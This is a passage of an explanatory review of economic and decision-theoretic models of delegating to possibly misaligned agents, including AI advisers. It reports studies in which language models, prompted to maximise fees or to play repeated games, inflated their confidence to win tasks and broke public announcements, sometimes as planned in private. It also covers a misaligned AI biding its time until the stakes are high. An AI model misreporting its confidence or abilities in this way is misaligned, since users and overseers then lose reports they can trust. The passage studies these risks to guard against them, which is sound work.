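Experts do not always share the truster's payoffs. A financial adviser, for example, wants fees that the client would rather not pay, but many clients sensibly hire one. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when to delegate to such an agent, weighing its alignment (how closely its values match the truster's), its accuracy, and its reach (the range of problems and options open to it).

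The first case is a truster who would let the agent make any decision at all. If the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, trusting it this much requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must have that preference too. The requirement is strict because some decisions matter only if the agent has one particular set of beliefs and values. In such a decision she can reason as if she had already learned what they are, so if the agent disagreed with her, she would do better to decide for herself.

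A person can accept much more misalignment in an agent if she delegates only certain decisions to it. She should delegate a decision if she gains more from the agent's better information than she loses from its different values. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she either takes the contents or leaves the box shut for 0. The contents average 2, so she would open it. If an agent with her values first learned one amount that was not in the box and then decided for her, she would average 2.33. But the agent in the example also gets a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3 for opening the box, with equal probability. The bonus sometimes leads it to open the box when she would want it shut, and the penalty sometimes leads it to leave the box shut when she would want it opened, so she averages 1.92. She loses more from the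 agent's misalignment (0.42) than she gains from its information (0.33), so she should decide for herself.

In the next example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. The average is −12.50, so the person would never open it on her own. An agent with her values and the same sort of hint would earn her $29.17. This agent values each amount at its square root, keeping the sign, so it treats a loss of 400 as −20 and a gain of 225 as 15. It therefore opens the box too readily, but it still earns her $22.92, so delegating is rational despite the misalignment.

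Herrmann and colleagues say she should delegate even if this agent charges $50, but according to the outcomes they list, she would lose an average of $2.08 if she paid only when the agent opened the box and $27.08 if she paid every time.

The options an agent can reach can matter even when it has the same beliefs and values as the truster. In another of their examples, the truster can choose whether to open any of three boxes and averages 0.67 per box. The agent can also reach two better boxes, which raises its average to 1.9. The truster should delegate if the agent's average over the problems it would face is at least as high as her own average over the problems she would face.

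The person in the delegation example would not give her ordinary task to an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. But if the agent could take on a task worth 14 that she could not do at all, delegating would return 14 × 0.6 − 1 = 7.4, more than the 6 she gets by working alone. If failure at the bigger task caused a further 10 in damage, the return would fall to 3.4, and she should refuse. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent that wanted to minimise her payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best one. However, an agent that can do more may also have much worse options available.

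Herrmann and colleagues compare agents with different reach by subtracting gains from losses. This score counts a missed gain as a loss and also leaves it out of the gains, so it penalises a missed gain twice as heavily as an equal loss. Comparing average payoffs avoids this double counting.

### Trust revealed by behaviour

An observer usually can't see whom a person trusts, but may be able to see what she accepts. Economists similarly infer preferences from choices. Li, van der Torre and Yu (2026), in *Revealed Epistemic Trust*, apply this idea to trust in a source of information. They describe the person's behaviour with an acceptance function α, which takes any set of statements A that the source might report and returns the statements in A that she accepts.

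In their "white-list" model, the person trusts the source on a set of statements T, and

α(A) = Cn(T ∩ Cn(A)) ∩ A,

where Cn(A) means everything that follows logically from A. She finds the trusted statements that follow from the report, and accepts whatever parts of the report they support. For example, a financial consultant tells a client that a company is worth investing in, and the client does not accept this. The consultant adds that the company's finances are excellent, and the client now accepts both statements. The client's behaviour fits a white list containing only the two statements joined by "and".

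A shopper may accept a salesman's claim that a camera is cheap, but withhold judgement on everything once he adds that it is of high quality. Li and colleagues explain this with a "black list", on which a person accepts everything except what would commit her to something she distrusts. A white list cannot explain it, because hearing more never makes a person with a white list accept less.

A white list can explain α if and only if α satisfies five conditions. The observer can then reconstruct the largest such list by collecting every statement that the person accepts when she hears it alone. This requires knowing how she would respond to every possible report. A real conversation supplies only a few of her responses, so the observer can check whether her behaviour is consistent with a white list but may not be able to tell what is on it.

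Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, infer a degree of trust from how much a person's probabilities change. A source states the likelihoods, σ, that it will send a given signal in each possible state. The person thinks σ may be wrong, so she applies Bayes' rule to the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ, where τ is her degree of trust and ρ is the likelihoods she expects if σ is wrong.

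Suppose she initially gives the agent a 0.5 chance of succeeding at a task. A tester then approves the agent. He says that he approves an agent with probability 0.8 if it will succeed and 0.2 if it will fail. If she trusts him completely, her probability rises to 0.8. If τ = 0.75 and ρ is 0.5 in both cases, it rises to 0.725, which is still enough for her to delegate.

Suppose the tester instead says he rarely approves anyone, with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. The ratio is the same, so complete trust would again give 0.8. With τ = 0.75 she reaches only 0.57 and keeps the task, because an approval that should be so rare makes her suspect that the tester has misdescribed his method. Noor and Yang compare such an approval to an email in which a colleague unexpectedly asks for money. They show that this sensitivity to rarity distinguishes incomplete trust from complete trust. They also cite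 an experiment by Hu in which 95 per cent of people behaved as if they lacked complete confidence in the information they received.

### What the truster must already know

To apply Total Trust, a truster must know how the expert's opinions relate to the truth. The man with the umbrella needed to know how often the forecaster gave each forecast and how often rain followed. Someone who knew only that she was a forecaster could not rule out that she was an anti-expert. A track record can provide this knowledge, but only if the truster can tell whether past forecasts were right.

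Deciding when to defer to an expert is hardest for the people who most need one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how novices with little background knowledge can trust supposed experts. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2025) addresses his question with a model based on reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats choices that have turned out well.

The truster must also know where the expertise ends. This is difficult with language models because people consult them on both personal and highly specialised matters (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*).

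A person deciding whether to defer to an agent whose values may differ from hers needs probabilities for what those values are and for which problems the agent will face. If she can't assign these probabilities, she may have to use worst-case rules, which protect her even if the agent is hostile. An agent deciding whether to rely on its own later reasoning faces an additional logical obstacle, because it may be unable to prove that this reasoning is sound.

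Finally, the person must know that the expert reports its real opinion, since an agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.6 may report 0.8 to get the work.

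## What happens when the agent has goals of its own?

If an agent profits from getting the work, or from doing it badly, its chance of success depends on what it stands to gain. The truster then has to predict what the agent will do once she has trusted it, while the agent is predicting what she will do.

### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe studied this problem with a two-move experiment in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Two strangers each start with $10. The truster may send any part of hers to the trustee, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then chooses how much, if any, to return. If she sends everything and he returns half of the $30, she ends up with $15 and he with $25, so both gain.

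Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last move first. A selfish trustee returns nothing because his move is the last. If the trustor sent him $10, he would end up with $40. She foresees this and sends nothing, so each keeps the original $10.

The truster doesn't need a perfectly generous trustee. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, show that sending money pays on average only if αpK > 1, where p is the probability that the trustee returns anything, α is the share he then returns, and K is the multiplier. With K = 3, she must expect to get back more than a third of the tripled sum. They also trained a program to play as truster, and it learned to send everything when αpK was 1.5 and nothing when it was 0.75.

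People trust more than backward induction predicts. Berg and colleagues had each pair play once and anonymously, so nobody could build a reputation, sign a contract or punish a cheat. According to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), 30 of the 32 trusters still sent money, and the average was $5.16. Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that the trusters lost money on average, and cite a survey that found that the return to trust in such experiments is around zero. So trustees typically return about a third of what they receive, which makes trusting a poor investment but is far more than a selfish trustee would return. Ashraf et al. suggest that social norms and the pleasure of being kind explain this. The backward induction is sound, but it assumes that people are selfish, and many aren't. A person who delegates to a software agent often doesn't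 know whether the agent is selfish.

The delegation example becomes a trust game if the agent can choose whether to make an effort. Suppose the cost of delegating, c = 1, is the agent's fee. Working properly costs the agent 0.5 and always succeeds, while shirking costs it nothing and always fails. The agent gets 0.5 by working and 1 by shirking, so it shirks. Delegating would therefore leave the person with −1, so she keeps the task, which gives her 6 and the agent nothing. If she had delegated and the agent had worked, she would have had 9 and the agent 0.5.

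### Repeated dealings

The prospect of more work can keep a selfish agent honest. Suppose the person delegates until the agent first shirks, and never again after that. If each task is followed by another with probability q, honest work is worth an expected total of 0.5/(1 − q) to the agent, while shirking on the first task is worth 1. The agent therefore does at least as well by working honestly if q is at least 0.5.

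Repetition makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there is still an equilibrium in which the agent would shirk if given a task, so no one delegates to it. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, describes a model in which a reputation can outlast the people who hold it. A seller who will trade only once buys a respected trading name, and can resell it at the same price if he treats his customer well. Cheating earns him 2 instead of 1 but makes the name worthless, so he is honest if the name costs more than 1.

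Trust breaks down if both parties know which task is the last. Suppose there will be exactly 20 tasks. The agent will shirk on the twentieth whatever has happened before, so the person will do that task themselves. The agent then has nothing to gain by working properly on the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier task, so the person delegates none of them.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) discusses the same unravelling in Reinhard Selten's story of a chain store that faces a possible rival in one town after another. Fighting a rival costs the store money, so its only reason to fight is to frighten off later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals to frighten, so the threat to fight fails there, and then in each earlier town as well. Kreps and Wilson thought this result conflicted with how reputations work in practice. They kept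 a known last town but made the rivals slightly unsure whether the store enjoys fighting.

Even a small chance that the store enjoys fighting can keep most rivals out. In one case, the rivals put that chance at 10 per cent, and each would enter if it thought the chance of a fight was below one half. With 100 rivals, the first 97 would stay out. An ordinary store would fight any early rival that did enter, because giving in once would show the others that it does not enjoy fighting.

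The same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose the person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is an honest type that always works properly, and she judges each of the 20 tasks on its own. In equilibrium she delegates if her probability that the agent is honest exceeds 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of tasks left. At 10 per cent this holds as long as at least 7 tasks remain, so she delegates the first 14. A selfish agent does the first 13 properly so that she keeps delegating. From the fourteenth it shirks some of the time, and she stops delegating after the first failure, if not before.

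Under the Beta model with a flat prior, the chance of another success after 13 in a row would be 0.93. But her probability that the agent is honest is still 0.10, because both types would have produced this record.

### Rising stakes

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful service. It may eventually benefit from exploiting that reputation, once the immediate gain from cheating exceeds the value of being trusted later.

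Suppose the selfish agent has 19 ordinary tasks and then a large one, on which cheating would gain it 50 and reduce the person's payoff by a further 10. Cheating on an ordinary task would gain the agent 0.5 but forfeit the chance at 50, so it does all 19 properly. If the person relies on the Beta model, her estimate is now 0.95, above the 0.85 threshold for a task with this much extra damage, so she delegates the large task. The agent cheats, and she ends up with −11.

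Good behaviour is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest agent would have been likely to behave worse. If a dishonest agent would never have cheated on those 19 tasks, good results on them leave a prior probability of honesty of 0.10 unchanged. If it would have cheated half the time on each of 5 other tasks, 5 good results raise that probability to 0.78. The estimate therefore depends on how tempting the past tasks were, which a simple count of successes leaves out.

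A common precaution is to start with small stakes and raise them. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses why this can help. In its model, an adviser who knows the facts repeatedly advises a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias. If the possible bias is large and the decision-maker's reputation is poor, the best equilibrium for both has stakes that grow over time. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

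Small stakes work here by giving the biased party a reason to delay acting on its bias, not by exposing it early. If it behaves well now, it will get better advice on larger decisions later. Both parties benefit while this lasts, but the largest decision comes last, when a biased decision-maker has no further reason to pretend.

### Reporting confidence for a fee

An agent with its own goals can also mislead through what it says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study messages that don't themselves affect either party's payoff and that the receiver can't check. When the two parties' interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. As their interests diverge further, the messages become less informative, until the receiver learns nothing from them.

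Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply this idea to an AI agent that reports how likely it is to succeed. Their user has the same choice as the person in the delegation example, and the cost of delegating is the agent's fee. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent privately learns its true chance of success, which is high if the task is easy for it and low if the task is hard.
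2. It reports either the high figure or the low one.
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she didn't, she learns nothing about how it would have done.

The agent has two hidden traits, honesty and ability. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic agent sends whichever report will earn it more in fees over the whole game. Ability is the probability that a task will be easy for the agent. The same observation can raise the user's opinion of one trait and lower her opinion of the other. For example, a low report may suggest that the agent is honest but not very able.

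Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of success on an easy task and a 0.4 chance on a hard one. The user's threshold for delegating is 0.7, and she expects half of the tasks to be easy for the agent. If she were certain that the agent was honest, she would delegate the easy half and do the rest herself.

Now let h be her probability that the agent is honest, and suppose every strategic agent always reports 0.9. High reports then come from all the easy tasks and from the hard tasks of strategic agents. The odds that a high report is true are what Arghal and colleagues call the trust index:

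Ψ = P(easy)/[P(hard) × (1 − h)] = 0.5/[0.5 × (1 − h)] = 1/(1 − h).

She should delegate on a high report if these odds are at least

Ψ* = (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 1.5,

which requires h to be at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3, a report of 0.9 means a true chance of 0.7.

Arghal and colleagues divide the user's possible beliefs into four regions, which determine what happens in the last round:

- **Distrust.** If h is below 1/3, she does the task herself whatever the agent reports.
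- **Conditional trust.** If h is above 1/3, she delegates on a high report, and every strategic agent sends one.
- **Blind trust.** Within the region of conditional trust, she may think the agent so able that she delegates even on a low report. This can't happen in the example, because the average chance of success is only 0.65. It could if she expected 80 per cent of tasks to be easy and gave honesty a probability of 0.2. If strategic agents then reported at random, even a low report would mean a 0.76 chance of success.
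- **The boundary.** If h is exactly 1/3, she is indifferent on a high report and may delegate with any probability.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the last round, a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so it sends whichever report earns the fee. In the first round it has a reputation to lose, but honest reporting still isn't an equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then claim 0.9, collect the fee and fail without losing her trust.

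How often a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on how much she trusts it. Suppose she knows that half the tasks are easy for the agent and doubts only its honesty. If strategic agents always bluffed on hard tasks, she would keep trusting the agent after a failure only if h started above 0.78. If h started between 0.42 and 0.78, she would keep trusting it after a success but not after a failure. Between 1/3 and 0.42, she would stop trusting it even after a success, because high reports come disproportionately from strategic agents.

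Suppose h = 0.5, where one failure would end her trust in the agent. If the agent bluffs on a hard task, it earns the fee now but has a 0.6 chance of losing the next one. It therefore always bluffs if it values the present fee at more than 60 per cent of the next one. If it is more patient, it bluffs on one hard task in six. At that rate, a failure leaves her indifferent between trusting it again and not, and she forgives it just often enough to make the agent indifferent between bluffing and telling the truth.

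The agent bluffs more when the user trusts it more. At h = 0.7 the patient agent bluffs on 61 per cent of hard tasks, and above 0.78 it bluffs on all of them. The user is more willing to excuse a failure when she thinks the agent is probably honest, which makes bluffing safer.

A strategic agent may also under-report by claiming a low chance of success on an easy task. This helps the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Since honest agents send high reports on easy tasks, she can treat a low report as the better sign only if she thinks most agents are strategic (h below one half).

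### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, in the first round of a two-round game. They told the model that it was a strategic agent of high ability and should maximise its fees. They also told it its true chance of success, 0.85 or 0.15, so that any false report would come from the incentives rather than a mistake about its ability. The user's threshold was 0.6.

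They varied the user's beliefs about honesty and ability and the weight on the present fee to create 100 situations. In each, they asked the model for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On easy tasks, it reported honestly 98 per cent of the time.

The model bluffed less than a perfectly strategic agent would. Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed 72 per cent of the time. The researchers had asked it to write down what it expected to earn from each report, and its estimates indicate why. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68 per cent on average. It also bluffed as though a failure could ruin its reputation, even where the user would have forgiven the failure. A model that understood the user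 better might therefore bluff more.

The rate of bluffing varied widely with the wording of the prompt, from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions. The headline figure comes from the version with the lowest rate. In a sixth version, which gave only the payoffs and the state of play, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must say the opposite of the truth. The researchers did not report the rates for that version.

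A second test used 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the model had to estimate its chance of being right. When the model was asked plainly, its average confidence was 0.82 and its accuracy was 73 per cent. In the game, its confidence rose to 0.86 and its accuracy fell to 67 per cent, so its overconfidence grew from about 10 points to 19. Answers given with at least 0.9 confidence were right 87 per cent of the time when the model was asked plainly and 74 per cent of the time in the game. The study doesn't explain why accuracy fell, so only part of the rise in overconfidence is clearly due to exaggeration.

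### What the user loses

Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who believed the reports in the first test would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained with an honest agent. A user who knew how often the agent bluffed would still lose about 48 per cent, because she could not tell which of the high reports were bluffs.

The delegation example shows the two kinds of loss. An honest agent raises the person's average from 6 to 7. If h is 0.5 and strategic agents always report 0.9, she averages 6.25 by following the reports. Knowing about the bluffs wouldn't help her, because following the reports would still be her best policy. If h is 0.2, following the reports gives her an average of 5.8. If she knew about the bluffs, she would do all the work herself and average 6, recovering 0.2 of the 1.2 she had lost.

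Greater ability reduces the damage but does not remove it. If all agents were strategic and bluffed as the model did, a trusting user would do better with no agent if fewer than 64 per cent of them had high ability. Even if all of them did, she would lose 36 per cent of the possible gains. These figures assume that low-ability and high-ability agents bluff equally often. In a smaller test, the model bluffed less when told that its ability was low, so the true losses are probably somewhat smaller.

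All the losses are calculated for an ideal user over two rounds. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed it would always bluff in the second. They argue that the second round can represent everything the agent expects to gain later. But their user never delegates a task to learn about the agent, as a person with many tasks ahead might.

The experiment also gave the model its objective. One model misreported its confidence when told to maximise fees and told that strategic agents need not be truthful, but this doesn't show that the model has such an aim in ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues think an agent could acquire such an aim without anybody intending it, since other researchers have found that training on human feedback can produce flattery and manipulation.

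The incentive to bluff also depends on how the agent earns its fee. Paying only for success would not remove it, because in the example a bluff on a hard task would still earn the fee 40 per cent of the time. If the agent earned 1 for a success and paid 1 for a failure, accepting a hard task would cost it 0.2 on average and accepting an easy one would earn it 0.8, so it would do better by reporting honestly. This works only if the agent cares about the payments, and the user in the Confidence Game cannot set them.

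### Broken announcements in repeated games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the language models GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6 over more rounds. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted, so the researchers could compare the announcement with both the plan and the action.

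How often each model broke its announcements varied widely between games. GPT-5.2 broke them 97 per cent of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where the players split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal, but 15 per cent of the time in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Where broken announcements were most common, the model had already stated its intention to break them in its private plan more than 90 per cent of the time. The plan is also text that the model produced, so it may not reveal what caused the action.

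False announcements did not always hurt the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive meal, but nearly all of them then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if they had all ordered the expensive one. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others did not. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

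In Kreps and Wilson's model, a selfish player behaves well early and badly near the end. Several of the language models did the reverse. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 per cent in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. GPT-5.2 became less honest in one game, the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. The share of announcements it broke rose from 10 per cent to over 30 per cent by the fifth round, then stayed high with no sudden change at the end. These results are weak evidence against the theory, because the games were not designed to include a hidden honest type for a selfish agent to imitate.

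The differences between games are a more immediate problem for a truster. In Weakest Link, Claude kept its announcement in all 1,000 observations. Starting from a flat prior, the Beta model would give a 0.999 probability that Claude keeps the next one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude broke 62 per cent of its announcements.

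## How far should an agent be trusted when its aims are unknown?

The agents in the last section wanted something definite, usually a fee, so the truster could work out when they would mislead her. If she doesn't know what an agent wants, she can't predict what it will lie about. In two recent economic models, she prepares for the most harmful behaviour possible. In one she limits how much the agent's advice can influence her, and in the other she limits what the agent can know and do.

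### Guarding against the worst adviser

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, model a truster with a better-informed adviser. With probability α, the adviser is aligned and reports what it really believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may say anything. The truster knows α, the alignment probability, but she can't check a report. She chooses the rule for responding to reports that maximises

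α × (average payoff if reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that false reports could cause).

The second term treats a misaligned adviser as an enemy who knows her rule and picks the reports that hurt her most.

In the simplest case, the world has two equally likely states, and the adviser knows which is true. The truster earns 1 for naming the true state and 0 otherwise. If she follows the advice, she is right whenever the adviser is aligned, which has probability α, so her expected payoff is at least α. If she ignores the advice and guesses, her expected payoff is 1/2. She should therefore follow the advice only if α is above 1/2.

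When α, the probability that the adviser is aligned, is below 1/2, a misaligned adviser could keep the user from gaining by doing the opposite of what it says if it sometimes tells the truth. For example, suppose α is 0.3 and an aligned adviser is always truthful. If a misaligned adviser is truthful two times in seven, half of all reports are true and the user learns nothing from them.

When there are more equally likely states, advice can be useful even if the adviser is less likely to be aligned. Suppose a program has a fault in one of ten files, all equally likely, and a programmer has time to open only one. A guess finds the fault with probability 1/10. If the adviser is aligned with probability α, and an aligned adviser always names the right file, following the advice finds the fault with probability at least α. The programmer therefore gains from the advice once α exceeds 1/10, or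 1/N with N equally likely states. To make the advice worthless, a misaligned adviser would have to ensure that each file was named equally often regardless of where the fault was, which is impossible if aligned advisers alone name the right file more than one time in ten.

### How far the low bar generalises

Dworczak and Smolin call the lowest level of α at which advice is useful "minimal viable alignment". They prove that it lies between 1/N and 1/2 if the adviser has finitely many possible opinions and the truster's decision is sensitive enough that any information is worth having. Above 1/2, advice always helps such a truster, because a misaligned adviser can cancel truthful evidence only with equally strong contrary evidence, and it sends too few reports to do so.

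Where the bar falls between these limits depends on what the adviser knows. If the adviser has K possible opinions and none of them is a weighted combination of the others, the bar is exactly 1/K. A perfectly informed adviser has one opinion for each state, so the bar is again 1/N. But Dworczak and Smolin also describe a symmetric case with a continuous range of opinions, where the bar is 1/2 regardless of the number of states.

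The condition that any information is worth having also matters. If one of two states has a prior probability of 0.9, the truster can always name that state and be right 90 per cent of the time. Following a perfectly informed adviser is more accurate only if α is above 0.9.

The person in the delegation example has just two options, which also keeps her bar high. Suppose, as in the last section, that half of her tasks are easy for the agent, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.4 chance. Delegating an easy task returns 8, a gain of 2 over doing it herself, and delegating a hard one returns 3, a loss of 3. Averaged over all tasks, the possible gain G is 1 and the possible loss L is 1.5. For a truster with two options and no information of her own, Dworczak and Smolin show that the bar is

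max(G, L)/(G + L) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

This threshold can never be below 1/2, whatever the number of states, because a misaligned adviser only has to swap the two recommendations. Above 0.6, the person being advised should follow every report, and below it she should ignore them all and do the work herself.

### Trust regions

Someone with more finely graded choices, or with information of her own, can trust an adviser partially. In one of Dworczak and Smolin's examples, a doctor decides whether to order more tests for a patient who is as likely to be sick as healthy. An AI reports a probability that the patient is sick based on an x-ray, and the doctor has formed her own probability from an interview. Before the x-ray and the interview, each probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two are independent given the patient's true condition. A correct decision is worth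 1.

If the AI were certain to be aligned, she would combine the two probabilities by Bayes' rule. Otherwise her best rule has a trust region, a range of reports that she takes at face value. When a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the AI had reported the nearest end of it. Dworczak and Smolin's formula gives these regions:

| Alignment probability | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
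| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

Suppose the doctor's own probability is 0.2 and the AI reports 0.99. If she took the report at face value, her probability would rise to 0.96 and she would order the tests. If the alignment probability is 0.75, she reads the report as 0.64. Her probability then rises only to 0.31, and she doesn't order the tests.

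A person who does not know whether an AI is aligned discounts its extreme reports most. A misaligned AI would send only extreme reports, because it does the most harm by pushing her as far as she will go in the wrong direction. She can therefore believe moderate reports, which come only from aligned AIs.

Both aligned and misaligned AIs send reports above 0.64. At an alignment probability of 0.75, an aligned AI sends such a report in 27 per cent of all cases, with an average belief of 0.82. A misaligned AI sends one in another 12.5 per cent of cases, when it believes the patient is probably healthy, with an average belief of 0.25. The weighted average of these beliefs is 0.64, so she should read any report above 0.64 as 0.64.

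A similar rule is optimal for any number of states. Dworczak and Smolin's proof starts from the truster's menu, the set of all responses she might give to a report. A misaligned adviser can get any response on the menu by sending the right report, so the damage it can do depends only on what the menu contains. Once she has fixed the menu, she should answer each report with the response that would be best if the report were true. If the ideal response isn't on the menu, she uses the one that would give her the smallest loss, and this is what moving a report to the "nearest" point of the region means.

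Adding responses to the menu helps the decision-maker if the adviser is aligned, but gives the adviser more ways to hurt her if it isn't. The best region balances this benefit against the risk. With two states the region is an interval, but with more states it can have a complicated shape, and Dworczak and Smolin don't expect to find a general formula for it.

The region also depends on the stakes. If a correct decision is worth more when the patient is sick, the whole region shifts upwards. The doctor then gives more weight to alarming reports and less to reassuring ones.

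### Limiting what the agent can know and do

In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the truster keeps the final decision. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, instead let the AI decide, within limits that a designer sets beforehand. The designer has a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Each patient helped counts as 1, each patient harmed as −1, and each untreated patient as 0. She knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients.

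She sets the treatment rate, which is the share of each group that the AI must treat, and limits how informative the AI's data can be. She does the latter by choosing data in which no pattern can show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below some floor or above some ceiling. Unlike her, the AI knows how the data relate to the outcome, and it picks the patients.

The treatment rate is easy to audit even when individual decisions are not. In a 2025 version of the model, Fudenberg and Liang did not fix this rate and had the AI report how the data related to benefit. Suppose the designer knows that 40 per cent of patients would benefit, and the data separate them from the 60 per cent whom treatment would harm. A misaligned AI could report that two thirds of the larger group would benefit and nobody in the smaller group would. This matches the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer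 can't detect the lie and treats the larger group, harming 60 per cent of patients. With the treatment rate fixed at 40 per cent, the AI could harm at most 40 per cent.

In the 2026 model, the designer scores each policy by its best and worst cases. In the best case the AI is aligned and the data are as helpful as the limits allow. In the worst case the AI is hostile and the data are as useful as possible for doing harm. Her score is

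η × (worst case) + (1 − η) × (best case),

where η is the weight she puts on the worst case. The policies for which neither case can improve without the other getting worse make up the "risk-reward frontier".

### One group of patients

Fudenberg and Liang consider a group in which four in nine patients would benefit from a treatment. With 180 patients, the treatment would help 80 and harm 100, so a designer without the AI would treat nobody and score 0. Here η is 5/8.

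If she sets no limit on the data and has the AI treat 80 patients, the best case is +80 and the worst is −80, for a score of −20. Having it treat only 40 gives +40 and −40, for a score of −10. The frontier is a straight line because each additional unit of gain in the best case adds one unit of loss in the worst. Treating fewer patients reduces the risk but doesn't improve this ratio, so without limits on the data she should use the AI only if η is below 1/2.

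Now suppose she sets a floor of 1/3 and no ceiling, and has the AI treat 30 patients. In the best case, the data identify 30 patients who are certain to benefit, and the AI treats them, for +30. In the worst case, it instead treats 30 of the other 150 patients, who each have a 1/3 chance of benefiting, so it helps 10 and harms 20, for −10. The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss. The score is 3/8 × 30 − 5/8 × 10 = 5, so the AI is now worth using.

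A ceiling on the chance of benefit that the data can show would make both the best and worst cases worse. If the ceiling were 2/3, the designer would need to have the AI treat 60 patients to make full use of the data. In the best case, 40 would benefit and 20 would be worse off, for a net of +20. In the worst case, the numbers would be reversed, for a net of −20. Data that identify clear beneficiaries let the designer hand over fewer patients and gain more from each, so she has no reason to impose a ceiling.

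Choosing the floor, by contrast, involves a trade-off, because a higher floor protects patients from a hostile AI but leaves an aligned one with fewer clear beneficiaries to find. Here a floor of 0.2 would score 0 and a floor of 0.4 would score 3.3, while the best possible floor is 1/3.

When most of a group would benefit from treatment, the limits are reversed. Without the AI, the designer would treat everyone in the group, so the AI's job is to choose whom not to treat. She lets the data identify patients who would clearly be harmed, but may limit how clearly the data identify those who would benefit.

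### Which groups to hand over first

Fudenberg and Liang find that the designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the share who would benefit is closest to one half. In a group where one patient in ten would benefit, the floor can't exceed the average of 0.1. A hostile AI can therefore always find patients whose chance of benefiting is 0.1 or lower, and treating one of them loses at least 0.8 on average. When four in nine would benefit, the floor can be almost 4/9, and the average loss per treated patient can be as low as about 0.11.

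In both groups, an aligned AI could gain 1 per treated patient. The designer should hand over some of the first group's patients only if (1 − η) × 1 is greater than η × 0.8, or η < 0.56. The cutoff is 0.9 for the second group, and would be 0.71 for a third group with a benefit rate of 7 in 10. As the designer becomes more cautious, she withdraws the AI from the one-in-ten group first, then the seven-in-ten group, and finally the four-in-nine group.

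This ordering assumes that helping a patient and harming one count equally. If harm counts for more, the threshold for treatment is above one half, and the ordering depends on an adjusted distance from that threshold.

### Where the alignment probability would come from

Neither model gives the truster a way to estimate how likely the agent is to be aligned. Dworczak and Smolin take this probability, α, as given. The guaranteed payoff of any rule is linear in α, so a truster who is unsure of α can use her average estimate for a single decision.

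Overestimating α, the probability that the agent is aligned, can lower a person's return, though. In the delegation example, following the agent's reports returns 7 per task if the agent is aligned and 4.5 if it is hostile. If the person puts α at 0.7, she follows the reports and expects at least 6.25. If α is really 0.5, she is guaranteed an expected return of only 5.75, and she would have done better to do the work herself.

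A record of good advice may not show that an adviser can be trusted, since a misaligned one could be waiting for higher stakes. In *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen also warn that standard tests of alignment would be inadequate for advanced AI.

Fudenberg and Liang avoid the problem by treating η as a preference rather than a probability. But the right policy at η = 0.5 is completely different from the one at η = 0.95, and it is hard to see how a designer would choose between these values without some view of how likely the AI is to be misaligned. Fudenberg and Liang suggest a future version in which the designer learns about alignment from early outcomes, at the risk of early harm.

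### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

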